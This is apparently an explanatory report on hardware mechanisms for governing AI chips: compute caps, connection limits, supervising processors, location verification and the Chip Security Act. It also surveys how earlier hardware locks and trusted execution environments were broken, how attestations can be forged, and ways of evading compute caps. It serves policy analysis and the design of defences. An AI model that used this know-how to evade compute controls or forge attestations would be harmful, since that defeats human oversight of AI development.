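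People outside the chip therefore have to judge purpose. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how affected people might control an AI agent's computing budget. In it, hardware attests to facts, such as which AI model ran and how much computation it used. A separate process decides whether the agent did harm, and the parties can challenge its finding.

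### Caps on total computation

A chip cannot determine what a program is for, so many proposals restrict quantities that a chip can measure. One is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up most AI work. Models trained with more computation are usually more capable, so a cap on computation roughly limits capability.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, proposes limiting the total computation that goes into a model's output to $10^{27}$ FLOP and the speed at which the model runs to $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. A system running at the full permitted speed would reach the total limit in $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days. The forum post *Crypto-fed Computation* proposes enforcing a cap with digital tokens, which chips would spend as they calculated, stopping when their wallet was empty.

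Counting is harder when many chips work together. Suppose chip A does 3 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. Each of them does 2 more units and sends its result to chip D, which does 1. If every chip just passed on a running total, D would receive 5 from B and 5 from C, add its own 1, and get 11. The true figure is

$$3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8,$$

because A's work reached D by two routes. Petrie and Aarne would have each chip keep a separate count for every chip whose work contributed to its data.

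An owner could also hide earlier work by loading its results as if they were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners explain incoming data to an auditor, or that the system delay it. Small amounts could enter without an explanation, but the system would record them to keep them from adding up to a large amount.

A correct count can still understate what a model can do. The loopholes Ansari lists include adding a little training to an already powerful model, teaching a small model to imitate a large one, and enlarging a model after training it. Developers can also shift computation from training to use, which Aguirre's limits would cover. Petrie and colleagues add that a developer could train several networks separately, each below the cap, and send each question to the most suitable one. They expect such a system to perform worse than a single large network, so regulators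 could account for this by setting the cap lower.

Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware. He thinks tamper-resistant metering is plausible but still needs research. Aguirre himself calls computation a very imperfect proxy for capability and thinks better algorithms may require lower caps or make caps largely irrelevant.

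### Limits on connections

A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In 2024, RAND researchers proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a group of preapproved chips. Under Aguirre's similar "allow-listed connections", the hardware holds a list of the chips that each chip may connect to. Both are whitelists of machines, which are easier to maintain than whitelists of programs because a data center changes its chips far less often than its code.

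Ansari reports that one proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comments, would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Petrie and Aarne put the speed of the H100's fast connections at 900 gigabytes per second. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Chips could copy it in about 0.16 seconds over the fast connections, but would need 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. That delay is serious if they must exchange updates thousands of times.

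Encryption could enforce the list, since only approved chips would have the keys to read one another's data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on those fast connections would take about 3% of an H100's computing power.

A connection limit doesn't restrict what the chips do within their group. It also works only while training needs fast connections, and developers are finding ways to train without them. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet speeds. He rates chip-level connection limits as speculative, and found no published estimate of a speed limit that would prevent the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing. As chips get faster, regulators would also have to shrink the permitted groups. Aguirre expects his limits might eventually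 apply to single GPUs.

### A second processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the design by Petrie and colleagues, puts the AI chip and a supervising processor in a tamper-proof case. It could combine these limits with more detailed rules. An early description, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without ruining the device, and that the authorities be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

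The supervising processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It could, for example, cap computation or halt a large training run until the model had passed a safety test.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to check a job besides the restricted framework. The processor could record hashes of the chip's memory at random moments, and auditors could later ask the developer for the matching data and an explanation. The processor could also look for suspicious patterns automatically, but a dishonest owner might keep altering a forbidden job until it passed. An honest developer who set off a false alarm might have to reveal trade secrets to clear it up.

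The developer could instead declare each operation, and the processor could repeat a random sample to see whether the results matched. Suppose it rechecks one result in 100 and the developer has falsified 500. The chance that it misses all of them is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007,$$

or less than 1%. The records would be large, however. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second, and the processors would have to summarize it as they went. A RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), also relies on declarations. The owner would state whether each job was training or inference and where the weights and data were, and software would compare this with the code and data.

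Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide from code alone, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this limit matters in practice, because the processor can record the operations a program performs instead of predicting them.

The original plan for FlexHEG was to check every rule on the device, so that owners would never have to report anything. Petrie and colleagues now think this is unlikely to be feasible. The processor cannot detect malicious intent, and many safety properties still lack definitions precise enough for it to test. Some information would therefore have to go to the authorities.

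FlexHEG remains mostly a design, although a prototype exists that takes detailed power measurements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the processor into their leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the processor to existing machines, perhaps by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but owners might be able to disconnect it more easily.

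### Where a whitelist could work

Whitelists suit work that rarely changes, such as serving a finished model to customers. The weights and the code that runs them can stay the same for weeks. A company that updated its model once a month would need 12 approvals a year, compared with 12,500 for the research team. The company might also want the whitelist because chips that run only approved code make its model harder to steal.

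Petrie and colleagues would let a chip run some jobs without an operating license. These could include popular models, together with their safeguards, and common simulations. Only people who needed general-purpose computing, mainly developers, would then have to apply for a license. But someone may discover a model's dangers long after the authorities have permanently approved it.

Approving a model also does not control what its users will ask it to do. A model that follows instructions and writes code is like an interpreter in this respect. The signed package would have to include the filters that screen requests and answers, and the company would still have to watch for misuse.

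A whitelist of programs is unworkable for research and general-purpose computing, because the key holder would have to approve either thousands of small changes or tools that can run anything. A regulator could still limit who has the chips, how many work together and how much they compute, but it would have to learn the purpose of the work from the people doing it.

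## How well have hardware locks held up?

A limit on computation or connections is useful only if the chip's owner can't remove it. Game console makers have worked on this problem for decades because copied games reduce their sales, and for most of that time they failed. Chen (2019), who had worked on the security of Microsoft's Xbox One, said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. He presented the Xbox One as an exception.

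### Three game consoles

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and its lock failed in December 2010 because Sony had reused the same random number in its signatures, although the signature method requires a new one each time. Researchers showed that outsiders could use this mistake to work out the private key. Anyone could then sign software that the consoles would accept. Sony's next updates brought in new keys, but a console stayed open if its owner refused the updates. Petrie's main design for AI chips uses the same signature method, so the same mistake by a key holder could open every chip at once.

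The Nintendo Switch's hardware lock held for just over a year. The console went on sale in March 2017, and in April 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Boot ROM of its Nvidia processor. That code can't be changed once a console leaves the factory, so Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had yet to build, and the millions it had already sold are still vulnerable.

The locks on Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, held for more than 12 years. According to the conference abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft signed and protected each layer of software separately and kept changing the keys. Breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones, so most flaws were useful only until the next update. Flaws in the Boot ROM of the console's security processor would be the exception, but Microsoft's engineers kept that code very small and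 hardened it against physical attack.

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he had broken the Xbox One's hardware security by interfering with the chip's voltage. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses and compares it to an earlier attack on the Xbox 360. Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but the attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* considers it impractical for widespread use. The attack also came years after Microsoft had stopped making the console. Pure Xbox (2026) notes that hackers broke into other consoles, such as Sony's PSP, while they were still on sale.

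A lock that held for 12 years would outlast most AI chips, which become outdated within a few years. However, console attackers are mostly hobbyists and pirates with modest budgets, and the hobbyists usually publish what they find. A government that had broken the locks on a rival's AI chips would keep quiet about it, so a lack of published attacks would be weaker evidence of security for an AI chip than for an Xbox.

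### Nvidia's limiter on mining

The closest precedent for restricting what an AI chip computes is a limiter that Nvidia put on its graphics cards. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned coins by running huge numbers of calculations on graphics cards, and in 2021 they were competing with gamers for the cards. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its mining speed.

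Nvidia accidentally disabled the first version of its mining limiter by releasing a driver without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. A signature check could not have prevented this, because the driver came from Nvidia. The company then introduced a new version and extended it to most of its range over the summer. By August 2021, the mining software company NiceHash had brought limited cards up to 70% of their full mining speed.

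NiceHash announced on May 7, 2022, that its software could fully unlock some of the cards, as reported in The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). Independent testers confirmed the result. The software at first worked on all the limited cards except two models with a newer version of the limiter, and NiceHash later unlocked those to 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The limiter had lasted little more than a year, and for much of that time it had worked only partly. It has had little purpose since September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using miners.

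NiceHash needed skill and time to find a way around Nvidia's limiter, but miners could then use that method just by downloading a program. Nvidia had already been paid for the cards, so it may have had less reason to defend the limiter than a government would have to defend a lock on AI chips.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Many proposals for AI chips rely on trusted execution environments, which cloud companies already sell to customers who want their data kept private even from the company running the machine. Researchers broke the leading versions, made by Intel and AMD, several times in the autumn of 2025. In September KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham that uses a device costing less than €50. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a similar attack, WireTap, at about the same time.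 Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which also worked on newer servers. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

All three attacks require access to the connection between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a memory location held "yes", then "no", then "yes" again, an observer who could read neither word would still see the first encrypted value return. Attackers can use these repetitions to recover secrets.

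Those secrets include the private keys that machines use to sign attestations. Nvidia's protection for AI work on its GPUs relies on the same processors, so TEE.fail could also defeat GPU attestation. An attacker could run an AI job on an unprotected GPU while presenting it as protected, and a regulator would receive a false report with a valid signature.

AMD said in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its product was never designed to withstand physical attacks. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). For the two earlier attacks, Intel pointed to a feature of its newer server processors that adds some protection against Battering RAM, and advised customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had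 used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but said that the software countermeasures its discoverers recommended would probably be expensive.

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that uses a device costing under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker needs brief physical access and control of the server's software. DDRop makes the processor accept old data from memory as current, much as a chip without rollback protection accepts old firmware. On one Intel system, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestations. The effects on AMD's system were more limited. Software alone can't easily fix the flaw, and both companies again said their products were not designed to resist physical attacks.

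Manufacturers have a reasonable case for excluding physical interference from their promises. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, argues that the attacks confirm they were right to do so. The system protects customers from a cloud company's software and remote staff, but relies on the company not to attack its own hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers gave up physical resistance to make the protection fast. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes, partly because of their effect on performance, but notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack.

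A guarded data center doesn't help a regulator in the same way, because the company guarding it may be the one the lock is meant to restrain, and the guards would let that company's engineers in.

### Why some breaks spread

The damage from breaking a lock depends partly on how hard it is to unlock each additional machine and on whether the maker can fix the flaw in machines it has already sold.

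| Lock | What it took to open another unit | Could the maker repair units already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | Software signed with the stolen key | Only if owners accepted updates |
| Nintendo Switch | Access to the console and free software | No |
| Xbox One | Physical work on each console | No |
| Mining limiter | A download | Only if owners installed new drivers or firmware |
| Trusted execution environments | Cheap equipment and access to each server | Not with a simple software patch |

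The PlayStation 3's lock and the mining limiter failed in the most damaging way, because others could copy one group's work with almost no effort. Gaasedelen's attack also affects every original Xbox One, but someone still has to work on each console, so the maker has some protection even though the flaw is permanent.

Flaws in firmware are easier to repair than flaws in silicon. In December 2025, AMD released new firmware for a different weakness in its trusted execution environment, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. That attack also needed physical access and fell outside what AMD promises to protect against, but AMD chose to fix it with an update. Fixing the way its processors encrypt memory would require changing the hardware.

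Even a good patch works only if the owner installs it. People usually want updates that protect them from thieves, but an owner trying to escape a lock has reason to refuse an update that strengthens it. A key holder could withhold operating licenses from chips with old firmware. But it would rely on each chip's attestation to identify the firmware, and an owner who had extracted the attestation key could forge the attestation.

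### From a secret project to a state

How strong an AI chip's lock must be depends on who wants to open it. O'Gara and colleagues use three settings that CNAS defined in 2024. In the minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In the covert setting, they will spend substantial sums but still need to keep their work secret. In the open setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

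Petrie designed his embedded off-switch mainly to resist a covert attacker, such as a secret project with $1 billion and experienced hardware engineers. His more ambitious goal is for the switch to withstand a state that openly tries to unlock the chips. Such a state might have helped design or make them, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

He doesn't try to protect every individual chip. His goal is to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers, which he puts at 10,000 or more, because one unlocked chip adds very little to an attacker's ability to train a powerful model. A project with $1 billion that needed 10,000 chips could spend, on average,

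$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = \$100{,}000$$

on opening each one, if it had no other costs.

Suppose it costs $50 million to find a way through lock A, but only $100 to open each chip afterwards. Opening 10,000 chips would cost

$$50{,}000{,}000 + 10{,}000 \times 100 = \$51{,}000{,}000.$$

Suppose lock B costs only $5 million to break the first time, but every chip then needs $200,000 of laboratory work. The total would be

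$$5{,}000{,}000 + 10{,}000 \times 200{,}000 = \$2{,}005{,}000{,}000.$$

The secret project could open all 10,000 chips with lock A for about a twentieth of its budget, but with lock B it would run out of money after fewer than 5,000. Lock B might still look weaker because a demonstration against it would appear sooner.

Opening many chips would also be slow. If one machine took a week to open each chip, a laboratory with 100 machines would need nearly two years for 10,000 chips. By then the chips would have lost much of their value. The attacker might do better to buy older chips without locks, which manufacturers are still producing in large numbers.

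Petrie's thousands of separate security blocks are meant to make every chip expensive to open. Defenders usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that many locks on one chip reverse this, because the attacker must get past nearly all of them. Suppose an attempt to disrupt one block worked 99% of the time. The chance of getting past 1,000 blocks together would be

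$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Petrie would also vary the timing of the checks from block to block, so that an attacker couldn't disrupt them all at the same moment. Physically altering the blocks would be slow as well, because the smallest features of an advanced chip are too fine for most common circuit-editing tools.

The calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they all had the same design, one mistake could defeat them all, much as the Boot ROM flaw affected every early Switch. Petrie therefore recommends mixing different kinds of block. He also proposes that auditors check the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes.

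Opening each chip could also become cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter chips are falling in price. Chip factories need similar equipment to find faults in their own products, so a country with a large chip industry already has the tools and people who can use them. Businesses can also modify hardware in large numbers when it is profitable enough. In November 2023, reports described assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers, though that work was much simpler than opening a well-protected chip.

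### Could current chips keep out a state?

Most reviewers are pessimistic about today's chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cautioned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A firmware license on a current chip is very unlikely to stop a state, which could assign a whole laboratory to defeating the single check the lock depends on. Such a license might still deter a company that feared discovery or could not afford the research.

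*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, found that states could probably get around security features on AI chips until researchers make substantial progress. It calls for thoroughly checked, open designs for secure boot and tamper protection, which chipmakers would then have to adopt. It also calls for a reliable way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Without such a scan, a country could not rule out that a rival's supplier had hidden a back door in the chip. Chips later found to be insecure might have to be replaced, which would be expensive if the flaw affected every chip of that model.

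Better physical protection exists, but mostly for much smaller devices. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers developed many of the methods for smart cards and simple controllers. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so a sealed case must let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. Tamper sensors may also need constant power, even during shipping.

False alarms would be another problem. If each chip's sealed case gave one false alarm every ten years, a data center with 100,000 chips would have 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. If the case responded by erasing a key or destroying the chip, each false alarm could interrupt a training run and ruin expensive equipment. This response could also make ordinary repairs impossible.

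O'Gara and colleagues describe one alternative that needs no battery. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between cases, and the chip could calculate a key from them each time it starts. Cutting into the case would change its measurements, so the chip could no longer produce the right key. Combining several methods would make an attack harder still, especially if each one checked that the others were working. Nobody has yet tested these methods extensively on high-performance AI chips.

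### Seals and inspections

A regulator may be able to rely on a tamper-evident case instead of one that nobody can open. A tamper-evident case doesn't keep an attacker out, but an inspector can quickly see that someone has opened it. This could be enough against an attacker whose plan depends on avoiding discovery. It would also help with attacks like Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says can leave no trace on an ordinary server.

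Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner had opened 500 of the 10,000 chips in a data center. If inspectors checked 100 chips at random and could recognize a broken seal, the chance of missing all the opened ones would be about

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. The owner could improve those odds by hiding the opened chips, so inspectors would also need a complete list of the chips and a way to identify each one.

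Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adding monitoring devices outside the chips, along with interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. An owner who defeated the lock would still have to deceive the inspectors and keep the staff quiet.

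All of this requires the owner to let inspectors in. A state that no longer cared about discovery could expel them and work on the chips openly. Other governments would then know and could stop renewing the chips' licenses, but the only remaining physical obstacle would be the cost and time of opening each chip.

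## How far have governments and chipmakers gone?

The United States may soon require companies to keep track of the AI chips they export, but no government appears to have required AI chips to stop working when their operating license expires. Tracking can show that smugglers have moved a chip, but the chip still works, and officials can only prosecute the smugglers or cut off the buyer's future supply. A chip that needed a license would stop working when its next renewal didn't arrive.

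### What smugglers have moved

The US has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since August 2022, and a black market followed, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a third country, such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

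US prosecutors have brought roughly six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. In Texas, a ring allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million of chips. Prosecutors also charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with illegally sending $510 million of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. In August 2026, Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million.

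Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But these figures are a minimum, because they cover only the shipments that investigators or journalists discovered.

### Finding a chip with a stopwatch

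GPS can't solve the problem, because its signals are too weak to pass through data center walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip answers a message. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its own private key and sends back the answer.
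3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature to make sure the right chip answered.
4. From the elapsed time, the server calculates the farthest away the chip could be.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If the answer arrives 10 microseconds after the server sent its message, the chip can be no farther away than

$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.00001 \text{ s}}{2} = 1.5 \text{ km}.$$

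The calculation divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

Real answers take longer because the chip needs time to sign them, network equipment adds delays, and light travels about a third more slowly in optical fiber. But export officials usually need to know only which country a chip is in. Suppose the US has approved the sale of a chip to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and there is a landmark server in nearby Singapore. If the chip answers within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km from the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

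An owner can delay the response but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast response shows that whatever signed it is nearby. A slow response proves much less, because the chip may have been smuggled or the network may be busy. An offline chip sends no response.

The method also depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. If smugglers extracted the key, they could load it onto an ordinary computer near the landmark server and send the chip abroad. Attacks such as TEE.fail have already extracted keys of this kind.

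The equipment would be cheap. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Its researchers estimate that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers rented from Google, so the system might not need new ones.

Even a perfect location check would not identify a chip's users. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data center capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. They can use those data centers over the internet without moving the chips. US rules issued in mid-November 2026 therefore require overseas data centers that serve customers in certain countries to identify who is using their chips.

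### The Chip Security Act

Foster originally wanted to disable smuggled chips as well as track them. In spring 2025 he was preparing a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for both, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The rules would require a way to verify that exported chips were where their licenses allowed, and would prevent improperly licensed chips from starting.

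On May 15, 2025, Foster and seven other House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required tracking chips but not disabling them. Chipmakers would have had to include location verification in AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill's text, published in the Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have required exporters to tell the government if they received credible information that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill.

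In the proposed Chip Security Act, disabling chips remained only a subject for study. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a required assessment of further mechanisms, including ones that would check a chip's work, slow it down or shut it off.

Lawmakers later gave companies more time and more ways to comply. The first version would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, but the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), marked up that July, extended this to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

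The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-July, senators planned to add it to their version, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed the three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But support in Congress was growing after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former executive of a company suspected of smuggling.

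On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed to be included in the final package. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported the next day that the measures had changed very little. Before they could become law, congressional leaders still had to release the package, both chambers had to pass it, and the president had to sign it.

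### What companies would have to do

Bill Huizenga (2026) offered the House a detailed version in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data center chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism would have to allow a reliable check on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names.

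The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements, from a US company or another organization it trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks using landmark servers
- another method, or a combination, that it considers reliable.

Commerce could also choose different methods for different regions and companies. According to Eastland, the final bill will require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests lawmakers have kept this choice. A company could therefore comply without changing its chips.

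Inspections may be the weakest option. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for periodic inspections, not surprise ones. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the evidence. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that smugglers would try. Location checks are harder to evade because a server can ping a chip at any moment.

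Huizenga's version also gives Commerce more control over how strong the requirement is. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable." The June text requires only what is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so the department could recommend very little if it were reluctant to burden chipmakers.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines, the schedule would be:

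| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require |
| Late September 2027 | Commerce proposes rules |
| End of 2027 | Commerce issues the final rules and begins requiring the mechanisms |
| End of 2028 | Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms |
| End of 2030 | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms identified in that study |

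Commerce would repeat the study every year for three years. It would examine methods of preventing tampering and unauthorized use, how they affect performance, and whether they create new weaknesses. It would also have to estimate how much an attacker would spend to defeat each method on a large scale. The June text no longer explicitly requires a study of kill switches, but "unauthorized use" is broad enough to include them.

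### Does the bill ban kill switches?

In the June text, a clause on kill switches and geofencing (limiting where a chip will work) bars anyone from interpreting the act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality. Another clause does the same for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The bill's clause on kill switches would stop anyone from reading the act as an order to require them, but it would not prohibit them. Nvidia could still build one voluntarily, and the text leaves Commerce's powers under other export laws unchanged. Commerce could also argue that its optional power to require stronger mechanisms falls outside a clause about what the act directs it to do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it says the bill explicitly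 forbids kill switches.

Until congressional leaders publish the final text, nobody outside the negotiations can confirm that the clause has survived, though Eastland's report of minimal changes makes that likely.

### Could Nvidia do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's question about it.

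Foster cosponsored the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical. His account also conflicts with what former congressional staff told the news site Semafor, as summarized in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). They said Nvidia insisted in 2025 that the tracking would take entirely new technology and be easy to fool.

The technical evidence mostly supports Foster. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Petrie pointed to Nvidia documents showing that the company's processors already contain the key needed to sign answers. The H100 demonstration showed that the method works on a chip that companies already use. IAPS thought a full system might take as little as six months.

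Nvidia and Foster may have had different tasks in mind. A company can easily locate an honest customer's chips once their firmware can answer a ping. Catching a smuggler who has extracted a key or disconnected the chip is harder, and nobody has tested the method on a large scale against determined smugglers. Critics also worry that tracking could create new security weaknesses. The bill would not require Commerce to use pings, however, so doubts about them are weak evidence that the whole requirement is infeasible. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that pings would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

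### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not say whether the software could help prevent smuggling.

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialize in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came days before CEO Jensen Huang testified to Congress. It makes the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible harder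 to defend.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. But the new requirement is Nvidia's own policy, which it could change, and it applies only to some cloud providers. A shell company that buys chips to resell them has a strong incentive to avoid installing the software. Site visits and limits on resale matter more for those buyers.

### Proposals to switch chips off

Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, the part of his plan that the Chip Security Act left out. According to Infobae, each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

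Foster will be in the majority party when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and he says the Nvidia scandal has increased his colleagues' support for checking where chips are. But the industry would find a bill to disable chips much harder to accept than one to track them. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that putting kill switches in chips "would be a gift to hackers." The June text includes an assurance to companies that the Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, and Foster's next bill would remove that assurance.

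In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, proposed a wider halt in *Plan A*. The plan would let either the United States or China stop the chips in data centers. One way to do this would be to make each chip require two operating licenses, one from each government, so that either could stop the chips by withholding its signature.

That would also change the purpose of the lock. Foster's proposal is meant to stop smuggled American chips, but a joint halt would have to cover chips in lawful use in both countries. It would have to cover chips made in China too, which Congress can't regulate, so the plan depends on an agreement between the two governments. The US could adopt a licensing law for American chips by itself.

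### Old chips, slow designs and other suppliers

None of these measures would put a lock on chips already sold. Nobody appears to have published a count of all the unlocked AI chips in use, but partial figures are large. US chipmakers had received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese buyers, according to House records cited by The Korea Times. That is 88 times the 10,000 unlocked chips that Petrie considers enough to be a serious concern. Fewer may have been delivered, because Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s under its licenses.

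The June version of the Chip Security Act applies its main requirement when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A chip already in a foreign data center would not need a new mechanism if it stayed with the same owner, although Commerce could still try to verify its location. Nvidia could offer a firmware update that adds location checks to some of these chips, which honest owners might install but smugglers would not.

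Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. If Congress passed a licensing law at the end of 2027 that required new circuits, the first compliant chips would probably appear between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. Until then, companies would keep buying chips without those circuits. A firmware lock could arrive sooner but would be weaker.

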